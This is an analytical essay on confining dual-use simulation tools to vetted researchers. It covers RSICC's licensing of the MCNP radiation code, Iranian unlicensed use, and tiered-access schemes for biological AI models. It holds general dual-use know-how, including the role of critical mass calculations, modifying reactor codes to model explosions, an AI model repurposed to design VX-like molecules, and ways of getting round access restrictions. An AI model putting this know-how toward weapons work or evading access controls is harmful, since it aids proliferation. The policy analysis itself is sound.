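# Whether Dual-Use Simulation Tools Can Be Confined to Vetted Researchers

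## What a dual-use simulation tool is and what confining it would mean

A dual-use simulation tool is software or a trained AI model that predicts how a real system would behave and is useful both for legitimate research and for causing serious harm. Engineers, biologists and security staff use such tools to try out designs or actions without a real test, and weapon designers, attackers and manipulators can do the same. The tools' owners include government laboratories, companies and universities. Many of them use controlled access, meaning any arrangement that lets only approved people use a tool or dataset. They check applicants, attach licences, apply export law or keep the software on their own servers. People disagree about whether the tools then stay with the approved people.

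### Why simulation has security value

Weapon designers need to know whether their designs work, but real tests are expensive, visible and sometimes forbidden. The United States began a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) describes how high-performance computing then became central to keeping existing warheads safe and reliable. Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, does part of this work and reports that the same simulation tools now help engineer many other products.

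Nuclear tests are also hard to hide. In September, the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear blasts (NNSA, 2026). A computer simulation produces no explosion to detect. It also gives other states no reason to test. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts*, an article for Defense News, that specialists agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

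The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), treated simulation as weapons work in its own right. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, counted the deal's limits on weapons research among its most innovative elements. They barred Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices." This ban is hard to enforce because a calculation of how metal behaves under shock, unlike a nuclear test, can have an innocent explanation. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent Iranian academic papers, examined 157 of them closely and concluded that Iran was probably breaking the ban under civilian cover. Much of the work they flagged also has peaceful uses, so the survey is better evidence of what Iranian researchers can model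 than of why they model it.

Simulation only partly replaces tests. According to the National Academies study, the codes that support the current American nuclear stockpile still depend heavily on calibration against old underground tests and are not predictive outside the range of those data. Someone who stole such a code without the test records would therefore have less than its owners do.

Hypersonic weapons, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more, show the same pattern because of cost and time. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed high costs and failed tests among the concerns about American programmes in 2024, and *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop* describes waits of months or years for wind tunnels and flight tests. A good computer model of the air flow shortens these waits. Aerospace America's *Reducing the need for hypersonic tunnel testing* describes a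 US Navy-funded modelling project that would reduce wind tunnel tests but never eliminate them.

### Five families of tools

Particle-transport codes follow neutrons, photons and other particles as they cross matter, scatter and set off reactions. Hospitals and reactor builders need them to calculate shielding and doses, and a bomb designer needs the same calculations for the neutrons in a chain reaction. MCNP, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, is the best-known example.

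Aerodynamics codes calculate the flow of gas around a body. NASA's FUN3D can also model the chemistry of very hot, fast flows. NASA reports that its researchers and colleagues at Georgia Tech used the code to simulate the descent of Mars landers large enough to carry people. Much the same physics applies to a warhead re-entering the atmosphere.

A biological AI tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want that information, and so would someone trying to design a worse variant. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Alexanian and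 colleagues argue that accuracy itself is part of the danger, because better predictions reduce the laboratory work and expertise that a project needs. Some of both is still needed. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the immunologist Lynda Stuart pointed out that such designs are only hypotheses on a computer until somebody makes them in a laboratory.

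An adversary simulator is software that imitates an attacker inside a computer network so that defenders can test themselves. Cobalt Strike is a commercial example that criminals also use. Turning a nuclear code's output into a weapon would take a great deal of engineering, whereas a simulated network attack is almost a real one. An adversary simulator that copies a password during an exercise really does copy it, and the exercise differs from a crime only because the owner has consented.

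The newest family simulates human populations with groups of AI agents, built on large language models, so that officials can try out a policy before applying it to real people. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives two examples of simulations that could be used to help or to harm. A model of the crowd at a large event could reveal weak points in an evacuation plan before any crisis, or show an attacker how to cause the most disruption and harm. A model of how immigrant communities behave could help a government design better support for work, schooling, housing and health care. It could also help nativist leaders find the most effective deportation strategy, or lend support to harsher border controls and unequal treatment of particular groups.

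The immigrant example is a problem for controlled access because the likely abuser is a government, and a government department would pass most checks on identity and institution. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between the good and bad uses to the balance of power between those who run the simulation and the people it portrays. They also doubt that anyone can yet tell when such simulations are right, since nobody can observe the effects of policies that a government did not choose. A faulty simulation can also do harm when well-meaning people run it, and restricting access will not help with that.

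### Vetting, leaks and affiliates

Vetting means checking a person's identity, institution, purpose and legal eligibility before granting access. Carter and Butchello propose checks that grow stricter with the tool's risk. For a low-risk tool, the owner would confirm the applicant's email address or phone number and some link to a relevant institution. For a medium-risk tool, the owner would also call the applicant or inspect a government identity document, and look for publications or other signs of a scientific career. For a high-risk tool, the applicant would have to document a specific project, and the owner might call a colleague who knows about it. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the customer checks banks use against money laundering.

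Legal eligibility can override all of this. NASA's *Request TetrUSS*, the application page for another aerodynamics package, limits the software to US entities, citizens and permanent residents, and the rules forbid sharing it with anyone else, even inside the United States. Exporters must also check the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

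A leak is any use or possession of the tool or data by someone who was not approved, whether through theft, sharing, resale or carelessness. The definition is deliberately broad, so a count of leaks will include cases that probably did no harm, such as a doctoral student borrowing a supervisor's login. Misuse by an approved user does not by itself count as a leak.

Many of the hard cases involve affiliates, meaning people or organisations tied to an approved or barred party through employment, contract, ownership or a shared identity. Gorwitz and colleagues quote an Iranian defence ministry spokesman as saying that SPND, the military research body they place at the centre of any Iranian weapons effort, has contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 companies. An applicant from one of those universities could truthfully state their name, department and civilian purpose, and the form might still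 not reveal the university's contract with SPND.

### Three questions about confinement

Confinement is the state in which only approved users can use the tool. It comes in degrees, and it lasts for a time. A claim that a tool "can" or "cannot" be confined usually mixes up three separate questions:

1. Who gets in? This depends on the vetting, and on whether the checks catch false identities and hidden affiliates.
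2. What can they carry out? An approved user may leave with the whole program, with a page of results, or with nothing but experience.
3. How long does the restriction matter? It loses most of its point once a substitute exists, meaning an unrestricted tool that does roughly what the restricted one does.

An owner can do well on one count and badly on another. Strict vetting achieves little if each approved person takes home a full copy and later grows careless with it. Even a tool kept on a well-guarded server is poorly confined if a university abroad publishes an equivalent the next month. How soon a substitute appears depends heavily on what its makers need. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure model, would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. Makers who needed the records of American underground nuclear tests could not buy them for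 a comparable sum.

### Copies and hosted access

What users can take away depends above all on how the owner delivers the tool. In copy distribution, approved users receive the software, data or weights to keep and run. (Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model; whoever holds them can run and alter it.) In hosted access, users run the tool on the owner's servers and receive only the results. NASA distributes FUN3D as copies. According to its entry in the agency's software catalogue, *FUN3D v.14.0.2 (LAR-20188-1)*, NASA releases it only in the United States and gives recipients the source code. Google DeepMind uses both methods for AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone may use a version of it online, while users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

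*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave an early account of why the difference matters. Software is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can read and copy. Hosting lets people use the tool without getting the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, which lets a visitor use those rooms without owning them.

A copy is different because the owner's later actions do not affect it. Cancelling the licence ends the user's right to run the program but leaves the file in place. A user who promises to delete it cannot prove that no backup survives. The owner might build in a lock, such as a check with a central server at every start, but someone who has the source code or the weights can often remove it. Each duplicate also works as well as the original. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list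 what the host of an AI model can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, spot odd behaviour, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all these powers over each downloaded copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse risks of released weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly.

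Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judged that downloadable models support more robust research than hosted ones, although their owners struggle to track misuse. Researchers who cannot open a model have trouble reproducing results or building on them. But hosting can let more people use a model, since they don't need the hardware or as much expertise. Carter and Butchello would relax the vetting by one step for any tool that its owner hosts with proper oversight. For example, anyone who wants the files of a high-risk model would need a documented project, while someone who uses it online would need only a good reason.

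### What exactly leaks

Hosted access can keep a tool's weights secure, but it does not confine the tool's outputs, because the service exists to deliver them to users. If a server returns the design of a toxin, the user has that design and can share it, even if the weights never leak.

A competent team can also build a model of equal performance if it has the code, the training data and enough computing power, as Carter and Butchello explain. An owner who releases the code and data has therefore in effect released the model to anyone who can pay for the training run. They infer that guarding unpublished data can be a way to guard the model. Stuart was less hopeful at the National Academies workshop, arguing that a determined wrongdoer could retrain the model on a different dataset. Both can be right, depending on how hard the data are to replace. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026)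 presents Carter and Butchello's plan to control tools alongside a proposal in the journal *Science* to govern the biological data.

Knowledge of how to build or use a tool can also leak. Sean Ekins, who runs a small drug-discovery company, told the same workshop how a team there had repurposed its AI model to design molecules resembling known poisons such as the nerve agent VX. The exercise was meant as a warning. A journal put an article about it online by mistake, and anyone could read it for a month. Strangers later approached Ekins wanting to use the technology for purposes that included chemical weapons, and he refused. The article had revealed that the method worked, but anyone who wanted the company's own model still had to ask for it.

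Owners sometimes release a tool with one piece missing. Microsoft researchers, for example, published a chatbot model called DialoGPT but held back the last bit of code needed to produce text. Shevlane observes that users could find replacements for that code online and so recover the complete chatbot.

### When evidence from data and AI models applies

Some of the best quantitative evidence on how approved users behave comes from restricted datasets and AI models, and very little comes from simulators in the narrow sense. This evidence applies to simulators where the vetting, the contracts and the ease of copying are similar. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Carter and Butchello recommend something close to this for low-risk biological tools, so GISAID's experience with false or careless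 registrations would be a fair guide to what those tools would face. They also want licences for riskier tools to forbid any onward sharing, and the best available evidence on whether users would comply is how well people have kept the same promise about restricted datasets.

Medical records, model weights and flow codes are all files, and an approved user with a copy can pass it on in minutes. A dataset that researchers may consult only on the owner's machines is more like a hosted tool, so its record is little evidence of whether software can be confined once users have their own copies. The harm from a leak also differs, because a medical record can injure its subject as soon as a stranger reads it, while an aerodynamics code does harm only after someone with the skill and money builds a missile.

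## How a controlled-access regime works: the MCNP radiation code

MCNP, the particle-transport code from Los Alamos, has a complete system of access controls, and most of the rules and forms are public. People outside the laboratory get the code from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), an office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that dates from 1962. Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, reports that the office has more than 2,000 packages in its catalogue and over 15,000 active customers in more than 100 countries. Timothy Valentine directs the office, so these are its own figures.

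RSICC mostly distributes copies of the code, so it has to learn what it can about users before they receive it, and it depends heavily on their word afterwards.

### What MCNP calculates

MCNP stands for Monte Carlo N-Particle. A user describes a shape, the materials in it and a source of particles. The program then follows one particle at a time, drawing random numbers to decide how far it travels, what kind of atom it hits, and whether it scatters, disappears or splits a nucleus. Tables of nuclear data supply the odds of each outcome. The program averages the results over many thousands or millions of particles to calculate quantities such as the radiation dose behind a shield.

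For uranium and plutonium, the central result is the multiplication factor, k:

k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, runs steadily when k is exactly 1, as in a working reactor, and grows when k is above 1. A safety engineer uses MCNP to check that k stays below 1 in a fuel store, but a weapon designer can use the same calculation to find how much metal would take k above 1.

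Gorwitz and colleagues cite a 2016 talk in which Matthew McKinzie, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, explained that MCNP can calculate critical masses for any fixed arrangement of fissile material and reflectors. But the metal in an exploding bomb moves, so a designer also needs codes for shock waves and high explosives.

### Checks before approval

A new customer registers by giving their full name, employer or university, its postal address, every citizenship they hold and their residency status. The email address must belong to the institution; Valentine rules out Gmail and Hotmail. RSICC sends the download to that address, so an impostor would need access to the mailbox. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code*, a university address also helps RSICC verify that students on remote courses are enrolled there. The email requirement is one of the few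 points at which RSICC checks a fact about the applicant instead of relying on the applicant's word. The check is weaker for self-employed customers, who may enter "SELF" as their organisation.

Citizenship decides what happens next. The governing regulation is Part 810 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 810, which covers exports of nuclear technology and assistance that are unclassified but not public. NNSA administers it for the Secretary of Energy. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) was the first comprehensive update of these rules since 1986. They offer two routes:

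- **General authorisation** covers countries on a list called Appendix A, as long as the technology is not sensitive. The exporter does not need a separate government decision for each recipient.
- **Specific authorisation** is a decision by the Department of Energy on a particular case. Countries outside Appendix A need it, and so do their citizens.

The second route can therefore apply to a visiting doctoral student who never leaves an American campus. If someone has passports from both a listed and an unlisted country, the unlisted one counts. RSICC does not normally give such applicants a copy, though in limited cases it lets them use the code on a secure cloud server. The department also changes the list; in February 2023 it removed Colombia and Egypt and broadened Mexico's listing, which had covered only one nuclear plant.

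Some activities need specific authorisation for foreign recipients from any country. They include uranium enrichment, reprocessing of spent fuel and the manufacture of fuel containing plutonium.

Much depends on citizenship, which applicants to RSICC declare and later warrant to be true. Government-required background checks, which the fee helps pay for, may expose a false claim. But Valentine's list of what a customer must supply at registration does not include a passport or any other identity document, so a person with an undeclared second nationality could plausibly be approved.

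The applicant also writes an end-use statement describing the planned calculations and their purpose. RSICC (2026) warns customers that it rejects vague requests and that research, training or education is not a sufficient answer. Valentine gives criticality safety calculations for storing and transporting commercial reactor fuel as an example that would pass. Applicants must declare any work on the fuel cycle, ship propulsion or space, since federal rules restrict these uses. RSICC asks for the statement in the first person because regulators want to know what the individual will do, not what the organisation does.

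Reviewers can judge whether the stated purpose is legal and makes technical sense, but they can't see what the applicant will calculate. A would-be weapon designer who knows some medical physics could write a convincing paragraph about radiotherapy. The statement of purpose is more useful for identifying honest applicants who do not realise that federal rules restrict their project. It also leaves a record that investigators can later compare with what the person did.

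RSICC must then screen every organisation against the government's lists of denied parties, including the Entity List. This check uses outside information, so it does not rely on the applicant's promises. It works well when a listed institute applies under its own name, but poorly when a university has an undisclosed defence contract. RSICC sensibly addresses one version of this problem by requiring contractors to register under their employer rather than their client.

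According to Los Alamos, a well-prepared student request typically takes two weeks. RSICC charges most customers $940, or $1,182 if they need the more extensive export and nonproliferation reviews. People who work or study in an American nuclear engineering department pay nothing.

### Source code and executables

Every request for MCNP must include an end-use statement. Applicants who want the source code must also explain why the executable, the ready-to-run program, would not be enough. Without that explanation, RSICC sends only the executable. NNSA must approve any release of source code to someone who is not a US person, and Los Alamos advises foreign applicants to request the executable if they want to avoid delays.

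The distinction probably exists because source code is much easier to change. An executable consists of machine instructions that are very hard for people to read. A programmer with the source code can see how each method works, add new physics, or connect it to another program.

Gorwitz and colleagues describe how reactor-accident codes could help a weapons programme. These codes already model a sudden rise in power that melts and scatters the core, and with modifications they can model a fully uncontrolled chain reaction. Taiwan, which once had a nuclear weapons programme, used a reactor-safety code called AX-1 to study the course of a nuclear explosion.

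Withholding the source code does not prevent misuse of MCNP's existing features. Anyone with the executable can enter the size and composition of a metal sphere and calculate its critical mass. The extra restriction on source code makes MCNP harder to adapt, which would matter most to a programme that already had skilled programmers.

### How SCALE came under Part 810

SCALE, a suite of nuclear codes written at Oak Ridge, covers criticality safety, reactor physics and shielding, so it overlaps with much of MCNP. In April 2023 RSICC described an export restriction on only SCALE's source code. RSICC now applies Part 810 to every version, including the executables, and distributes the suite only to US persons and citizens of Appendix A countries. Others can get restricted or cloud access in limited cases.

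Access to the executable was already partly restricted before the change. RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, a form dated 2016, records a Department of Energy policy of reviewing requests for any RSICC code from people who were in unlisted countries or were citizens of them. The department could still approve these requests. The change brought SCALE under the regulation itself and made its users subject to the penalties for breaking it.

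RSICC dates the change to February 2023, but its director's presentations are inconsistent. Valentine's slides from June 2023 include SCALE in one list of Part 810 codes and omit it from the next. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2024), a slide deck for a February 2024 review, described the assertion of control as "under consideration" and a formal letter as imminent. Valentine (2024) repeated this almost word for word in December. The February 2023 date may mark the department's decision rather than its formal notice, but for well over a year RSICC gave conflicting accounts of the law on one of its two most requested products.

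RSICC distributed more than 10,000 copies of SCALE between 2010 and mid-2023. The new control also covers old versions, but those copies were already on users' computers.

### Promises after delivery

Customers accept two agreements when they apply, and sign by entering a PIN. Under RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code*, only the named person may use the copy, and only for the stated purpose and while employed at the named organisation. The user may make backup copies but no others, and may not pass the code on. Each licence covers one version, so someone licensed for MCNP5 may not open MCNP6.1.

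Since February 2015 the licence has explicitly ended when the user changes jobs or purposes. Valentine maintains that this limit was always implicit in RSICC's licences.

The other document is the export control agreement. The 2016 form prohibits distribution to any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. The user warrants that they are not on any of the government's lists and that they will not use the software for weapons of mass destruction. The form also bars military, missile and spacecraft work unless the US government sponsors it. RSICC can check the user's name against the lists, but it has to trust the user about everything that happens after delivery.

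RSICC also relies on this trust when a user leaves a job. The user is supposed to tell RSICC, then return or destroy the software. Those who destroy it send photographs of the broken DVDs, though many users will have no DVDs because RSICC now delivers its packages by download. RSICC also asks people who change organisations for a statement that they have removed the program from their computers.

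RSICC has some leverage over returning customers. It will not complete a new request from someone who has changed organisations until that person has accounted for the old software. A graduate who leaves nuclear work, or who is content with an old version, never faces this check.

Shared computers get closer supervision. If an institution puts MCNP on a server, every administrator who could open the files needs a licence, even one who never runs the code. The administrator must ask each user for a copy of their licence, confirm that they still have the same employer, and send RSICC an updated list of users by the end of each November. RSICC can compare the list with its own records, which gives it a regular check that doesn't depend on the user's word. However, the administrator usually works for the same institution as the user and has little reason to look for violations. RSICC gets no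 such annual list for users who run the code on their own machines.

### Penalties and investigations

The Department of Energy can fine people who break Part 810. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Issues Final Rule for Civil Penalties Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives a maximum of $112,131 per violation per day. Until February 2023 the department could fine only wilful violations, but it can now also fine unintentional ones. The department says Congress clarified its authority to impose the fines in the defence act for fiscal 2019.

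Penalizing honest mistakes makes sense for a regime with thousands of careful but busy users. RSICC warns that letting unlicensed IT staff reach the software may count as an export violation, and a university could easily do that by accident. The threat of a fine gives the university a reason to set its file permissions properly. The threat is much weaker for a foreign laboratory with no assets or staff in the United States.

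RSICC's records also help investigators after the fact. Valentine reports that the Department of Energy's inspector general, the FBI and the US Attorney General's Office have all used them in investigations of RSICC customers. Valentine does not give the outcomes, so we know that the government sometimes follows up on suspicions, but not how often it finds a leak.

### How many copies go out

RSICC counts packages, and one customer may receive several. Its fiscal year runs from October to September. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Valentine, whose quarterly counts for MCNP and SCALE add up to the annual totals shown. Those for 2025 come from *NCSP Quarterly Progress Report (FY-2025 Q3)* (2025) and *FY2025 4th Quarter Reports* (2025), both from the Nuclear Criticality Safety Program, a federal programme that helps to fund RSICC.

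| Fiscal year | All packages | Universities | MCNP | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,861 | 1,484 | 1,682 | 972 |
| 2024 | 5,027 | 1,530 | 3,029 | 1,004 |
| 2025 | 2,273 (April to September) | 1,626 (requests, full year) | 1,025 (April to September) | 596 (April to September) |

The total rose by 30 percent in fiscal 2024, while the number going to universities rose by only 3 percent. MCNP more than accounts for the increase. RSICC sent out 1,216 copies of MCNP between October and December 2023, about three times as many as in the same months a year earlier. Valentine attributes rising demand partly to new versions of the codes. Each version needs its own licence, so many of these copies probably went to people who already had an older one. Distribution in the second half of fiscal 2025 was similar to that in the second half of fiscal 2024, when RSICC distributed 1,081 copies of MCNP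 and 631 of SCALE.

The programme's monthly figures for fiscal 2025 add up to 915 copies of MCNP sent to universities, although its report gives the total as 815. Almost half went out in February and September, probably because whole classes applied at once. Los Alamos and RSICC both encourage instructors to write the end-use statement for their students. This is practical, but it means reviewers assess the course more than each student. Most of these students will leave their universities within a few years, and their licences end when they leave.

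Most packages stay in the United States, which accounts for 44,381 in Valentine's 2023 table covering the past decade, followed by Canada with 1,746 and France with 1,211. China, which is not on the Appendix A list, received 146. This shows that the system sorts requests by product and person instead of excluding every unlisted country. The 146 packages could be any of RSICC's products, many of which fall under looser rules than MCNP, so they are not evidence that anyone in China received MCNP.

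### Unlicensed use in Iran

The best public evidence of unlicensed use comes from Iran, whose companies and citizens cannot legally get the code from RSICC. In their survey of Iranian papers, Gorwitz and colleagues found that MCNP and its variants were the most common codes for neutron calculations. The papers they cite include:

- a 2021 paper from Islamic Azad University on software that runs MCNPX, a variant of the code, together with a nuclear data program;
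- a 2020 paper by two researchers at Imam Hussein University, which Gorwitz and colleagues link to the former weapons programme, on how far beta particles penetrate silicon;
- a 2022 study of the radiation dose to the heart and lungs during breast cancer treatment;
- a 2016 conference paper on the critical mass of uranium at enrichments from 15 to 96 percent.

This part of Gorwitz and colleagues' evidence does not depend on their inferences about Iran's intentions. Several of the papers name MCNP or MCNPX in their titles. The researchers do not seem to have been hiding their use of the codes, and most of the subjects are ordinary nuclear science. One group reported using a modified version of MCNPX, which suggests but does not prove that the source code had also reached Iran.

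These papers are strong evidence that some people excluded by RSICC's rules have obtained MCNP anyway, but they do not show how the code reached Iran. A licensed user abroad may have passed it on, an Iranian student may have brought it home, or someone may have stolen it from a laboratory's server. The copies could also be old. Los Alamos has since merged MCNPX into MCNP6, so a single copy from many years ago could account for much recent work.

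Valentine claims that RSICC has distributed more than 150,000 packages "without issue," but mentions federal investigations in the same presentation. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Iranian papers, unless every copy used for them came from somewhere else. At most, the claim means that RSICC knows of no serious problem with its own deliveries. RSICC rarely hears from users after delivery, so it would not know of most leaks.

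A count of papers cannot supply the missing number, because one leaked copy can serve a whole department and lead to dozens of publications, while someone working on a weapon would publish nothing. Gorwitz and colleagues also chose their 157 papers because the subjects were relevant to weapons, so the papers are not a fair sample of Iranian science, let alone of MCNP users worldwide. Some Iranian groups have written their own neutron codes, and open particle-transport codes are also available.

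The leak rate for MCNP is currently unknown. RSICC could learn more by checking the names on published MCNP studies against its licence records, which list each customer's employer, version and purpose. This would identify graduates who kept a copy and researchers in barred countries, but would miss anyone who does not publish.

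## The case that vetting can confine the tools

Supporters of vetting argue that good checks would keep most people who would misuse the most dangerous tools from getting them, and would make the rest easier to catch. They rarely promise that a restricted tool will never leak. Under the most detailed recent proposals, which concern biological AI tools, owners would mostly host the riskiest tools themselves and monitor how people use them. These proposals therefore depend less on users' promises than RSICC's licences do.

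### What the argument assumes

The argument starts from the claim that few people need the riskiest tools. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone with no institution and no advanced research project to have independent access to a tool that can design pandemic pathogens, just as such a person should not work unsupervised with live pathogens. If so, owners can make the checks strict without bothering many researchers. For general chatbots, Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, estimates from data on the use of Anthropic's models that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85 percent of queries. That figure is an average across all chatbot users, and a virologist might run into the check every day.

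Supporters also believe that tool owners can identify legitimate users. Biological designs still need laboratory work, and laboratories belong to universities, hospitals and companies that already vet their staff. Checking content is harder than checking users. Software can compare a new design with known pathogens, but Feldman and colleagues point out that this misses designs unlike anything known, and that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new sequence will cause disease. Wybitul gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and a person who wants a virus to escape immunity need the answer. Either can lie about their purpose in a chat, but forging a passport or biosafety certificate takes more work.

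Vetting can also deter misuse. People who know that a tool's owner has their real name and a log of their activity have more to fear from misusing it, and their employers have a reason to supervise them.

Finally, supporters assume that most would-be misusers lack the skill or patience to get round the checks. Feldman and colleagues say their scheme works best against lone actors, and concede that a well-funded state could set up a front institution. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which mid-2025 AI models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage at laboratory tasks relevant to virology. But so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since. As they get better at coaching beginners, owners can rely less on misusers being unskilled.

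These assumptions don't account for qualified scientists with bad intentions. Marshall and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity, among the main obstacles to vetted access. Supporters answer that owners can monitor users after approving them. Feldman and colleagues propose comparing each user's activity with their declared purpose, though they accept that a careful insider could stay within the limits for a long time.

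### Checks that grow with the risk

Carter and Butchello drew up their framework after interviewing people who had run or considered such schemes. They sort tools into four risk levels:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on sequences from many species, with no laboratory validation | People with a confirmed email address or phone number and a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
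| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, plus a firmer identity check and a link to the scientific community | Those who pass the level 2 download checks |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data on what the variants do | The same, plus a documented project | Those who pass the level 3 download checks |

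A tool's level on the scale rises with new experimental data, designs very different from anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the upper levels than at the lower ones, which fits the claim that strict checks would affect few people.

There is no established method for assigning the levels, so they are only as reliable as the judgment of whoever assigns them. Most of the organisations in the case studies had assigned them ad hoc, with little guidance. Two owners could therefore put similar tools at different levels, and an applicant with something to hide would apply to the more lenient owner. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared rubrics that biosecurity experts have reviewed.

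The checks are less speculative, because companies that make DNA to order already use similar ones on their customers. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, which is more than Carter and Butchello would require even at level 4. Lighter checks make some sense for software, since a person with a dangerous design still has to obtain the DNA, but this reasoning relies on the DNA companies to carry out their own checks.

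A common objection is that vetting favors people at rich, established institutions, who can most easily show publications, grants and a well-known employer. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted more flexible criteria, particularly for researchers in poorer countries. The framework therefore lets applicants who lack the usual evidence offer a reasonable explanation. This helps honest newcomers, but it also makes it easier for impostors to gain access with a plausible false explanation.

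The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces the same problem as it builds an AI platform for responding to new diseases. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen promise stricter verification for riskier tools and clear, objective criteria set in advance. Participants in CEPI's consultations wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local context, which will be hard to reconcile with such criteria. Technical development of the platform has only just begun.

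Vetting also requires staff. The American national laboratories in the case studies had the people and computers to vet users, but a small academic group may lose the one person who handles applications. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* also reports an objection from a member of university promotion committees, who said that these committees have only recently learned to reward scientists for open-source tools and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. Carter and Butchello propose shared platforms that host many groups' tools and vet users for them. If a platform served scientists with a common funder, its staff would already know many of the applicants. But the platform would also hold a record of who studies what, and one interviewee warned that some scientists might refuse to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

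### Making institutions vouch for their researchers

Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply through their own institution, which would confirm the applicant's identity, assess the proposed use and vouch for both. The tool's host would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this. Before listing an institution, the host might look for a biosafety committee, a record of compliance or federally funded research already subject to oversight, and it would expect more of institutions that want riskier tools. The host would also refuse anyone on the Entity List or the government's sanctions and terrorism lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

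The second layer screens outputs. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and the host can freeze a suspicious result until a person reviews it. Feldman and colleagues imagine a researcher who has declared an influenza vaccine project and generates sequences resembling viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the designs fit the project and let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would lead to a closer investigation.

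The third layer monitors users' behaviour over time. A single odd request may mean nothing, but repeated flags, unusual access patterns or a drift from the stated research can together justify a review. People, not software, decide whether to suspend an account.

Users who lie or evade the safeguards lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such users could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share their exclusion lists so that a banned user could not move to another service. The threat of losing access gives institutions a reason to vet carefully, but it is more credible against a small college than a major university. A host that cut off a major university would stop the work of hundreds of innocent scientists and lose an important customer.

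Marshall and colleagues list uneven oversight as one obstacle, because institutions differ in their rules and their capacity to monitor people. Feldman and colleagues reply that each host can choose which institutions to trust and can see activity on its servers that the institution can't. They also point to the Federal Select Agent Program, under which American laboratories control everyday access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. That precedent offers limited support for a voluntary scheme, because the government also conducts security assessments of the people who get access. Feldman and colleagues suggest federal vetting for users of the riskiest models, but call it the hardest option to implement.

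Their comparison with banking has a similar gap. They note that banks check every customer and still process enormous numbers of payments, which shows that a large system can function with such checks. They give no figure for how much money laundering the checks prevent.

### One application under two frameworks

Suppose a postdoc at a small university hopes to develop a vaccine against many coronaviruses and wants to use a model that designs new versions of their surface proteins. The model's makers trained it on dangerous viruses and tested it with new laboratory data, so it belongs at Carter and Butchello's level 4.

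Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the postdoc applies to the model's owner. The university email address and website establish affiliation. The owner then confirms the postdoc's identity by video call or government identity document, and finds two papers the postdoc has published. If the postdoc wants to download the model, the owner also needs evidence of a specific project. This could be hard to provide, because postdocs often work on a supervisor's grant that describes the research only in general terms, but a call to the supervisor would probably be enough. If the postdoc only wants to use the model online, the owner can accept a good reason instead of project documents.

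Feldman and colleagues' scheme could stop the same postdoc much earlier. For a model this powerful, the host accepts applications only through institutions with proven oversight, and the postdoc's university has no biosafety committee and no history with the host. The postdoc's own record makes no difference. A larger university, perhaps a collaborator's, can act as sponsor by submitting the request, vetting the postdoc and taking responsibility for later conduct. The sponsor risks its own standing for an outsider, so a postdoc without good connections may not find one. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor as a useful sign of risk, but it may only show that the postdoc knows nobody at the larger university.

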